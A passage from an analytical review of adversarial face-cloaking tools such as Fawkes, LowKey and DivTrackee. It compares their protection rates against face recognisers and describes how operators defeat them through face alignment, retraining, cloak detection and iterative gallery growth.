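| MI-FGSM, through alignment | 76% | 65% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| SSM-Attack, through alignment | 99% | 99% | 89% | 74% | 53% |

The aligned laboratory test predicted the commercial results much better than the test on whole photographs did. It still overestimated protection against Amazon, particularly for SSM-Attack. Poor transfer to Amazon's unknown network probably accounts for part of the difference.

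Amazon's results also depend on a threshold that the customer can change. None of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10, so a threshold of 10 produced no false matches in the sample. At that threshold, the best method protected only 21% of photographs. With only 300 pairs, however, the false accept rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. An operator with a short list of suspects could tolerate that rate, but it would be too high for a service that searches the whole web.

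The team lists several other limits. MI-FGSM lost 56% of its original protection on the standard recognisers when pictures were prepared for the surrogates with the main test's settings, and 36% with each network's own published settings. The paired cosine shift on MobileFace often had the opposite sign from the shift on the other networks, and the team could only partly explain why. Repeating one experiment on different computers changed protection rates by up to 6.3 points. All the tests compare pairs or small sets of photographs, so they don't measure search in a large gallery.

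### Why two studies disagree about face detectors

Different face detectors draw different boxes around the same face. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested how much this matters, using 3,000 portraits of 300 people. They kept the same ArcFace network for computing and testing the perturbations, and changed only the detector or the interpolation, which is the formula for computing new pixel values when resizing. A LowKey perturbation computed with a detector called MTCNN gave these results:

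| Recogniser's detector | Average similarity to the clean original | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.58 | 100% |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% |
| Dlib | 0.56 | 96% |

LowKey's protection fell from 100% to 22% in the worst combination, where the perturbation was computed with CenterFace and tested with OpenCV. The Dlib row shows high similarity but hardly any matches, evidently because Dlib's threshold was high. Each detector had its own threshold, set for a false accept rate of 5%, so similarities from different detectors cannot be compared directly without their thresholds.

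Interpolation made little difference. LowKey's average similarity stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 for every combination of four common formulas. The same table shows an exception, which the paper doesn't discuss. The momentum method barely moved the embedding when computed with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel instead of averaging several.

Croft and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Parlayıcı and colleagues' later finding that the choice of detector hardly matters. MI-FGSM protected 24.4% of photographs in the later study when MTCNN located the face and 25.2% when RetinaFace did. The results differ because Croft and colleagues did not align the faces. Without alignment, a wider box gives the network a smaller face, and an off-centre box gives it a shifted one. Alignment corrects for most of this variation.

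Parlayıcı and colleagues' results support this explanation. They expected results on box crops to fall between those on whole photographs and aligned faces, but cropping reduced MI-FGSM's protection about as much as alignment did, and sometimes more. In one test on MobileFaceNet, MI-FGSM's protection rate was 75% on whole photographs, 20% on aligned faces and 10% on box crops. The four published methods that use box crops were therefore not tested under conditions milder than real ones.

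The studies also differ on whether protection weakens when the perturbation itself shifts the detected face. Croft and colleagues found that it does. When they ran MTCNN again on the altered pictures, LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30 because the perturbation no longer lined up with the crop it was computed for. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' test, the shift strengthened protection slightly because they had computed the perturbation on whole photographs rather than on a particular crop.

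To remedy this, Croft and colleagues average the loss over five detectors' crops and four random resizings at each step. This raised LowKey's protection rate against a recogniser that uses OpenCV from 66% to 90%. It weakened the protection when both sides used MTCNN, but all of those photographs stayed protected. Parlayıcı and colleagues' remedy addresses the problem more directly for a recogniser that aligns faces.

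### The user's other photographs

Most dodging tests compare the altered picture with its own clean original, which a deployed gallery may not contain. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore repeated their test on 142 people from the CelebA-HQ portrait collection, comparing each altered picture with up to nine other photographs of the same person. An altered picture counted as protected only if it matched none of them.

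| Perturbation and input | Compared with the clean original | Compared with the other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, whole photographs | 74.7% | 92.1% |
| MI-FGSM, aligned faces | 37.2% | 64.6% |
| SSM-Attack, whole photographs | 98.0% | 100% |
| SSM-Attack, aligned faces | 90.0% | 96.0% |

Protection was higher against the other photographs, even though the recogniser had several chances to find a match. Photographs taken on different occasions are less alike to begin with, and the threshold has to be higher because strangers also get several chances to match. On IR152 with whole photographs, the threshold was 0.228 for a single gallery picture and 0.322 for nine. Some unaltered photographs would also have failed to match at these thresholds, so the perturbation doesn't account for all the protection in the second column. The paper doesn't give the failure rate for unaltered photographs.

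A protected image can be more similar to other photographs of the person than to its own clean original, as the earlier example with angles showed. When both sides in Croft and colleagues' study used MTCNN, images protected with LowKey had an average similarity of −0.58 to the original and −0.25 to nine other photographs of the same person.

Protection also depends on how the operator combines the comparisons. If the recogniser averages the similarities to all of a person's photographs instead of looking for any single match, MI-FGSM protects 30.8% of aligned faces, down from 64.6%. With the alignment remedy, it protects 76.2%. Users can't know which rule an operator has chosen, and the rule may affect their protection as much as the choice of perturbation does.

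### One result or fifty

Measured protection also depends on how many search results the test counts. Fawkes removed some users from first place in Amazon's results but hardly any from the first 50. On eight networks that Cherepanova and colleagues trained, the right person appeared in the first 50 results for at least 96.5% of probes with Fawkes, practically the same as without cloaks.

Protection falls even when a system returns a list of only five candidates instead of a single match. In Yahn and colleagues' comparison, the earlier method AdvCloak protected 78.4% of probes by the top-1 standard and 68.9% by the top-5 standard, averaged over six recognisers. The share of probes that exposed the user therefore rose from about 22% to 31%.

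Rankings also depend on the size of the gallery. Suppose an altered probe picture is more similar to the user's stored photograph than to all but one in 10,000 pictures of strangers. In a gallery of 10,000, about one stranger ranks higher, so the user appears in the first five results. In a gallery of a million, about 100 strangers rank higher, and the user drops out of the first 50. The same picture can therefore fail to protect the user in a top-5 test on a small gallery but succeed in a top-50 test on a large one. An investigator can shrink the gallery by limiting the search to one town or workplace.

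### What an average hides about groups

A high average can conceal poor protection for some people. Suppose a method protects 95% of 800 people from one group and 70% of 200 people from another. The average is 90%, but people in the smaller group are six times as likely to be identified. The same method would average 82.5% on a test set with equal numbers from each group.

*FairDeFace* (2025) is a framework for finding such differences. It compares success rates by gender, by race and by combinations of the two. This invented example, with equal numbers in every cell, shows why the combinations matter:

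| Protection rate | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Men | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A comparison by gender alone or by race alone would find no difference, although the rates for individual combinations differ by 20 points.

*FairDeFace* also checks whether a method produces an altered picture at all, whether the picture looks good, and whether it keeps the general facial features it is meant to. Failures to process a photograph are easy to miss. If a program can't process 20 of 100 people's photographs but protects 72 of the other 80, its developers can report a 90% protection rate even though only 72% of the people are protected. If the failures are concentrated in one group, comparing only the finished pictures won't reveal that disparity.

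Fairness checks are rare. *FairDeFace* identifies only one earlier study of fairness in face obfuscation, and that study examined only the privacy of methods based on adversarial perturbations. Parlayıcı and colleagues' corrected rates are averages over everyone in their test sets, with no breakdown by gender or race.

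## Recognisers that are retrained or replaced

The tests so far mostly used recognisers not trained to resist the perturbation. An operator who keeps a photograph can later run it through a different recogniser, or train one to ignore the perturbation. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that poisoning therefore cannot give lasting protection. The user must choose a perturbation before posting, while the operator can choose a recogniser at any time afterwards.

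### The static and dynamic games

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the usual test of a cloak as a static game with three steps:

1. The user perturbs a set of labelled photographs, X, and posts the result, X′.
2. The operator collects X′ with its labels and builds a recogniser f from them.
3. The recogniser receives a new, unaltered photograph x. The user wins if f(x) is the wrong name and X′ still looks close enough to X.

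In their dynamic game, these steps repeat. The user posts new photographs in each round, and both sides may change their methods. The operator keeps everything it collected in earlier rounds.

Suppose the user posts photographs with cloak A in 2021, cloak B in 2023 and cloak C in 2025. In 2026 the operator finds a recogniser that B and C affect but A doesn't. The operator can then build the user's gallery entry from the 2021 photographs alone, so the quality of cloak C makes no difference. To stay protected, the user needs all three cloaks to work on every recogniser the operator tries, for as long as the user's face stays recognisable. The paper cites earlier research showing that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still identify them at 30.

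Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the idea of an arms race in which users respond to better recognisers with better cloaks, because a new cloak protects only new photographs. The operator can also download the user's tool and experiment with it, while the user can't inspect the operator's recogniser and may never learn that a cloak has failed.

### Training on other people's cloaked photographs

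The researchers tested the argument on FaceScrub, a collection of over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They put 70% of each person's pictures in the gallery and kept the rest as probes. In each run, one celebrity played the user and had all their gallery pictures cloaked at the tool's strongest setting. The recogniser returned the name on the nearest gallery photograph. The researchers repeated this for 20 users and averaged the error rate on the users' clean probes, which is the protection rate.

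On an ordinary extractor called WebFace, Fawkes and LowKey raised the error rate to between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. The researchers then adapted the extractor by running photographs of 265 of the other celebrities through the public tools and training the network to give the right name for both the clean and the cloaked versions. They discarded the layer that produced the names and kept the extractor. It had not been trained on the 20 users' cloaks, but it identified those users as reliably as everybody else. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, puts the error at 5% to 8% for protected and unprotected people alike.

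This training is easier than the adversarial training described earlier, which has to prepare a network for perturbations computed against that same network. Once a cloaked photograph is posted, its cloak can't be adapted to the new extractor. The result also held on PubFig, a second collection of celebrity photographs not used in the training, and for operators who train a classifier instead of searching for the nearest photograph.

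Some of this adaptation could happen by accident. A training set may contain both cloaked and clean photographs of the same people, because they forgot to cloak some or their friends posted uncloaked ones. Ordinary training on such a set teaches the network to treat cloaked and clean photographs alike.

### Detecting who uses a cloak

The operator can also train a network to spot cloaked pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small one on 25 people's photographs and tested it on 20 other people's, with equal numbers of clean and cloaked pictures. Precision (the share of flagged pictures that were cloaked) and recall (the share of cloaked pictures that were flagged) were both 99.8%. Even at Fawkes's weakest setting, recall was 98.4%. A detector trained only on Fawkes flagged 99.8% of LowKey's pictures, but one trained only on LowKey flagged 44% of Fawkes's.

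The 99.8% precision would not hold on the open web, where cloaks are rare. In the test, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean pictures. If one photograph in 1,000 has a cloak, a million photographs include 1,000 cloaked ones, of which the detector finds 998. It also flags about 2,000 clean ones, so only a third of the flagged pictures are cloaked. This hardly matters to an operator who wants to discard cloaked photographs, since only 0.2% of the clean ones are lost. It matters more if police single out people for using a cloak, another danger that the paper raises, because most of the flagged pictures would point to people who had never used one.

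### Oriole: cloaking the probe as well

The operator can also adapt by cloaking the probe. *Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021; a different team from the survey's) assumes that the operator has some clean photographs of the user. Fawkes moves a face towards a distant target, and anyone with the program can work out which targets it is likely to choose. Oriole therefore cloaks each clean photograph 20 times, once towards each of the 20 most distant targets, and trains the recogniser to label every version as the user. Before recognising a new picture of the user, Oriole runs it through Fawkes, which moves it to one of the 20 places that the recogniser already associates with the user.

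The test used 100 photographs of one person, half to make the cloaks and half as probes. Fawkes had reduced accuracy to 11–21% on four recognisers, and Oriole raised it to 71–88%. The second accounts that Fawkes's developers proposed wouldn't help against Oriole, which moves the probe away from their decoys before searching.

An operator with 50 clean photographs of somebody hardly needs Oriole, since it could put those photographs in the gallery. The experiment is more useful as evidence that an operator can train a recogniser on a predictable cloak. Adapting the recogniser using other people's photographs, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did, is the greater threat because it requires no clean picture of the user.

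### Waiting for another network

An operator can also do nothing and wait until somebody publishes a better extractor. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this operator "oblivious", since it needn't know that cloaks exist. They tested the cloaks on seven extractors that nobody had trained to resist them:

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
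| WebFace | Works; the network it was computed on | Works | Works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Works | Works |
| Celeb1M | Fails | 100% error; the network it was computed on | Works |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Works |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Fails: 16% error |

CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text network from January 2021, wasn't designed to recognise people. Without any adaptation, it identified 83% of clean FaceScrub probes and had an error rate of only 29% against LowKey. Training it on faces raised its clean accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers therefore averaged the parameters of the two versions:

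θ = 0.6 θ_faces + 0.4 θ_original.

The averaged network identified 92% of clean probes. Against LowKey, it still identified 84% of the user's probes, so LowKey doubled the error rate from 8% to 16%.

The dates support the case for waiting, but less clearly than the paper suggests. Fawkes 0.3 failed against networks older than itself, so its failure shows poor transfer, not the effect of time. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. The best example of waiting is parameter averaging, which other researchers published later in 2021 and which made the adapted CLIP both accurate and resistant. An operator who had collected photographs altered by LowKey that January could have used this technique on them by the end of the year.

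A separate experiment covers a longer period but uses everyday objects instead of faces. The researchers computed perturbations of up to 16 levels on four networks available in 2015 and tested them on later ones. A network from December 2015 named the main object correctly in 8% of the perturbed pictures, and one from October 2020 did so in 57%. Accuracy clearly rose over time, but unevenly, as one network from 2019 reached only 26%. The 2020 network was 83% accurate on clean pictures, so the five-year-old perturbations still lowered its accuracy by 26 points. The paper calls them "near-ineffective", which understates that effect, although a user hiding from a search service could hardly rely on them.

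### Newer face recognisers and multimodal models

In 2021 Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no face recogniser built on CLIP, but one now exists. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026) describes FRoundation, which adapts CLIP and DINO, both general-purpose image networks, to face recognition.

An older perturbation can still work against a newer recogniser. In the tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, plain MI-FGSM gave almost no protection against a newer 100-layer network that aligned faces, mostly because of the alignment. SSM-Attack with the alignment remedy still protected most photographs from the same network. The rate at which protection weakens as recognisers improve therefore depends on the perturbation. These tests measured evasion, so they don't show how long a poisoned gallery would stay effective.

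Multimodal language models, which accept pictures along with text, are another possible replacement. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked open models whether two photographs showed the same person, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% over six test sets, compared with 97.3% for a specialised face recogniser. On pictures taken 30 years apart, it scored 66% and the specialised recogniser 98%. Qwen2-VL's accuracy ranged from 60% on African faces to 77% on Caucasian ones, while the specialised recogniser's varied far less across ethnic groups.

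The models in this benchmark date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers could not test commercial ones because of their licences, so current models may do considerably better. All the photographs were clean, so the benchmark does not show whether a cloak would mislead such a model. Asking a multimodal language model about every pair would be far too slow for a gallery of billions. It would be more practical to have a fast extractor produce a shortlist and a multimodal model check it. The paper mentions earlier work that found that combining general-purpose models with face recognisers helped.

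### Running two recognisers

A resistant recogniser can be slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, and an operator may not want to accept that loss to identify a few people who cloak theirs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show that the operator can avoid the loss if a person checks the results. The system then returns one name from MagFace, the more accurate recogniser, and one from a resistant recogniser. This worked much better than returning MagFace's two best matches, because the two networks make different mistakes.

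To automate the choice, the system can run MagFace first and use the resistant recogniser only if MagFace finds no close match. The researchers set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed both recognisers. With either arrangement, the system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on clean pictures and still resisted cloaks.

The automatic version works because a cloak usually moves the gallery photographs far from all clean faces. A clean probe of the user then has no close neighbour, so the system tries the other recogniser. Users could prevent this by posting decoys for each other, as in FoggySight, so that a clean probe finds a close but wrong match. The operator could respond by running a cloak detector on the matching gallery photograph. Users would then need decoys that also evade the detector, and would have to post them before knowing which detector the operator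 will use.

### One clean photograph

All the error rates above are for users who cloaked every gallery photograph. When the researchers left one uncloaked, protection fell sharply, because their recogniser matches a face to the single nearest photograph. Wenger and colleagues mention that Clearview once identified someone from a picture that showed them only as a faint reflection in a mirror.

A photograph whose cloak no longer works has the same effect as an uncloaked one. The error rate on Celeb1M was 100% when all of a user's photographs had the Fawkes 1.0 cloak, but 6% when half had the older 0.3 cloak, which doesn't work against Celeb1M. People who started with version 0.3 therefore couldn't regain protection by updating.

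An operator can get around cloaking for almost everyone, without detecting or removing cloaks, by building its gallery only from photographs posted before the first cloaking tools came out in 2020. The method fails only for people who had no pictures online by then, such as children, and for people whose faces have changed a lot since.

### DynTracker: a gallery that grows with each match

A recogniser can also improve without any change to its network. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, consider someone who has one photograph of the user and wants to find the user's other photographs in a large collection. Their program, DynTracker, searches the collection, adds every picture it identifies as the user to the gallery under the user's name, and searches again. It stops when a round finds nothing new, usually after four to eight rounds.

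Suppose the gallery holds a clean photograph of the user at 0 degrees and one of a stranger at 140. The user has posted three protected pictures, which lie at 50, 80 and 100 degrees. In the first round, only the picture at 50 is closer to the user than to the stranger, so DynTracker adds it to the gallery under the user's name. In the second round, the picture at 80 is just 30 degrees from that new entry, so DynTracker adds it too. In the third round, it adds the picture at 100, which is 20 degrees from the one at 80. DynTracker therefore finds all three pictures, while a recogniser with a fixed gallery would have found only the first.

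The table gives the share of the user's pictures that a MagFace recogniser found, starting from one clean photograph.

| Protection | FaceScrub, fixed gallery | FaceScrub, DynTracker | CelebA-HQ, fixed gallery | CelebA-HQ, DynTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| AMT-GAN | 44.3% | 99.9% | 42.7% | 93.4% |
| CLIP2Protect | 33.8% | 98.0% | 22.6% | 94.6% |
| DiffAM | 39.7% | 98.3% | 43.4% | 94.9% |
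| DivTrackee | 6.8% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 52.4% |

The older methods gave weaker protection when the search started from a protected picture, even with a fixed gallery. For CLIP2Protect on FaceScrub, the share recognised rose from 34% to 80% because its pictures resemble each other. Protego reports the same problem with masks.

DynTracker also defeated poisoned galleries. With one LowKey photograph in the gallery at the start, a fixed recogniser identified 9% of the user's clean pictures, and DynTracker identified 99%. DynTracker adds the first clean picture it identifies to the gallery, and that one picture is enough to undo the protection. If each of 30 clean pictures independently has a 9.4% chance of being identified, the chance that at least one is identified is about 95%. A high protection rate per picture therefore helps little against a recogniser that adds the pictures it identifies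 to its gallery.

With Fawkes, the fixed recogniser found 39% of the pictures. This seems to contradict the finding that Fawkes fails against MagFace, but the gallery in this test started with one cloaked photograph, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' galleries held roughly 65 per person. A clean probe has more chances of a match when the gallery holds more cloaked photographs.

It is unclear how many people these results represent. Fan and colleagues describe a preliminary test on one person and a main test averaged over five people from each collection, but for three methods, the FaceScrub results are the same in both tests. A mistake about the number of people would probably not change the conclusion, because the pattern is the same across four collections and four recognisers.

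### DivTrackee and its limits

DivTrackee, the same team's remedy, is a text-guided makeup method like CLIP2Protect. It tries to make each protected picture x′ unlike the earlier ones. Apart from constants and the terms for visual quality, and with the embeddings left implicit, it minimises

cos(x′, x) + 0.6 max(0, 0.8 − cos(x′, a)) + 1.2 × average cos(x′, earlier pictures).

The first term moves the picture away from the clean original x. The second moves it towards a random face, a, chosen from 2,000 people, until the similarity reaches 0.8. Each photograph gets a new random face so that the pictures don't all move in the same direction. The last term penalises similarity to the ten most recently protected pictures. Removing the random faces raised DynTracker's success by about 15 percentage points, removing the last term raised it by about 30, and removing both brought it to as much as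 95%.

DivTrackee is an improvement, but DynTracker still found about a third of the pictures on FaceScrub and half on CelebA-HQ. Someone looking for the user's anonymous account may need to find only one picture. Protection was also weaker against the commercial service Face++.

One weakness of DynTracker is that a stranger added by mistake could lead it to add more. Fan and colleagues tested this with two people whom the recogniser was known to confuse with others. Each search began with two wrong matches, and later rounds added one more for one person and none for the other. But a gallery full of labelled photographs of other celebrities helps keep strangers out, because each stranger's picture is usually closest to another picture of that stranger. Most faces on the open web have no label, so errors could spread further there. An investigator can prevent this by checking each match before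 adding it.

### Replies to the case against poisoning

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that adaptive training on other people's cloaks might not help the operator if each user's perturbation depended on a personal secret. They found no tool that worked this way and call its design an open problem. The cloaks that the Fawkes team made with a private extractor still worked on Azure after the public ones had failed, which suggests that secrecy can help. But a little randomness isn't enough, because Fawkes 1.0 chose its surrogates at random and the adapted extractor still resisted it after training on only 50 people's Fawkes 1.0 photographs, along with a larger number from the other tools. A secret would also do nothing against an operator who waits for a network that is less sensitive to perturbations in general.

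Cloaks could also be computed using stronger surrogate models. The researchers expect that a cloak computed on CLIP as well would work against all the extractors they tried. This would help protect photographs posted in the future, but not those an operator already has.

The Fawkes team has argued that cloaks at least raise the operator's costs. But adapting the extractor takes very little computation. The fine-tuning took 500 steps with 32 photographs each, and the operator has to do it only once for all users. Recomputing the gallery takes more, because embeddings from different networks aren't comparable and every face has to be processed again. At an assumed thousandth of a second per face, 70 billion faces would take one processor a little over two years, or 100 processors about eight days. Any operator that upgrades its recogniser has to do this even without cloaks. An operator that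 had kept only the embeddings would have much more work, since it would have to collect the photographs again.

Temporary protection may also be useful. ICLR Blogposts accepts the paper's findings but supports technical tools as a stopgap, because legislation is slow and differs between countries. Ben Zhao of the Fawkes team was more optimistic. In a statement quoted by UChicago CS, he expected countermeasures to be short-lived and tools like Fawkes to remain significant in the long run. But in the Azure case, the original cloaks stopped working about six months after release.

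A few months of protection are enough only if the operator loses interest or deletes the photograph it is trying to match before a better recogniser is available. Suppose the police photograph a protest and search for a face in a gallery that contains only cloaked pictures of that person. If the search fails this year but they keep the protest photograph, they can repeat the search next year with a better recogniser. Temporary protection can also do harm, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn, when someone who would otherwise have stayed offline posts photographs because they trust the cloak.

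The study's limits don't all favour the same side. It used curated celebrity pictures and cloaked only one person in each gallery, which may have made recognition easier. On the other hand, it counted only the first match, although the police may look through 50. It also gave the tools faces that were already aligned, so the cloaks weren't tested against an unknown detector or crop. The small gallery is a more serious problem. A cloak that moves an embedding only slightly may not change which of 530 people is nearest, but it could let some strangers rank higher among millions. The claim that adaptation makes cloaks useless is well supported for galleries of this size but less certain at Clearview's scale. These limits don't affect the argument about who chooses last.

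### When evasion is different

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude evasion from their conclusion. They think it favours the user, because the operator has to commit to a recogniser and the user can then adapt to it. This is true of a scanner at a door that compares a face once and keeps no picture, but not of a photograph altered for evasion and then posted, because the user can no longer change it.

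| Situation | Who can still change something afterwards |
|---|---|
| A cloaked photograph in a gallery | The operator, who can replace the recogniser |
| A photograph altered for evasion and posted online | The operator, who can search with it again years later |
| A pattern worn past a camera that keeps no footage | The user, who can wear a different pattern next time |
| A pattern worn past a camera that stores its footage | Both: the user for the next visit, the operator for the stored one |

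Face paint, such as the patterns that Borsukiewicz and colleagues designed, is the clearest example of protection that a user can revise. If the cameras get a new recogniser, the wearer can wash off the old pattern and try another. But surveillance operators seldom announce upgrades, so the wearer may not know that a change is needed. A new pattern also does not protect the wearer in earlier footage, which the operator, if it was stored, can search again with the new recogniser.
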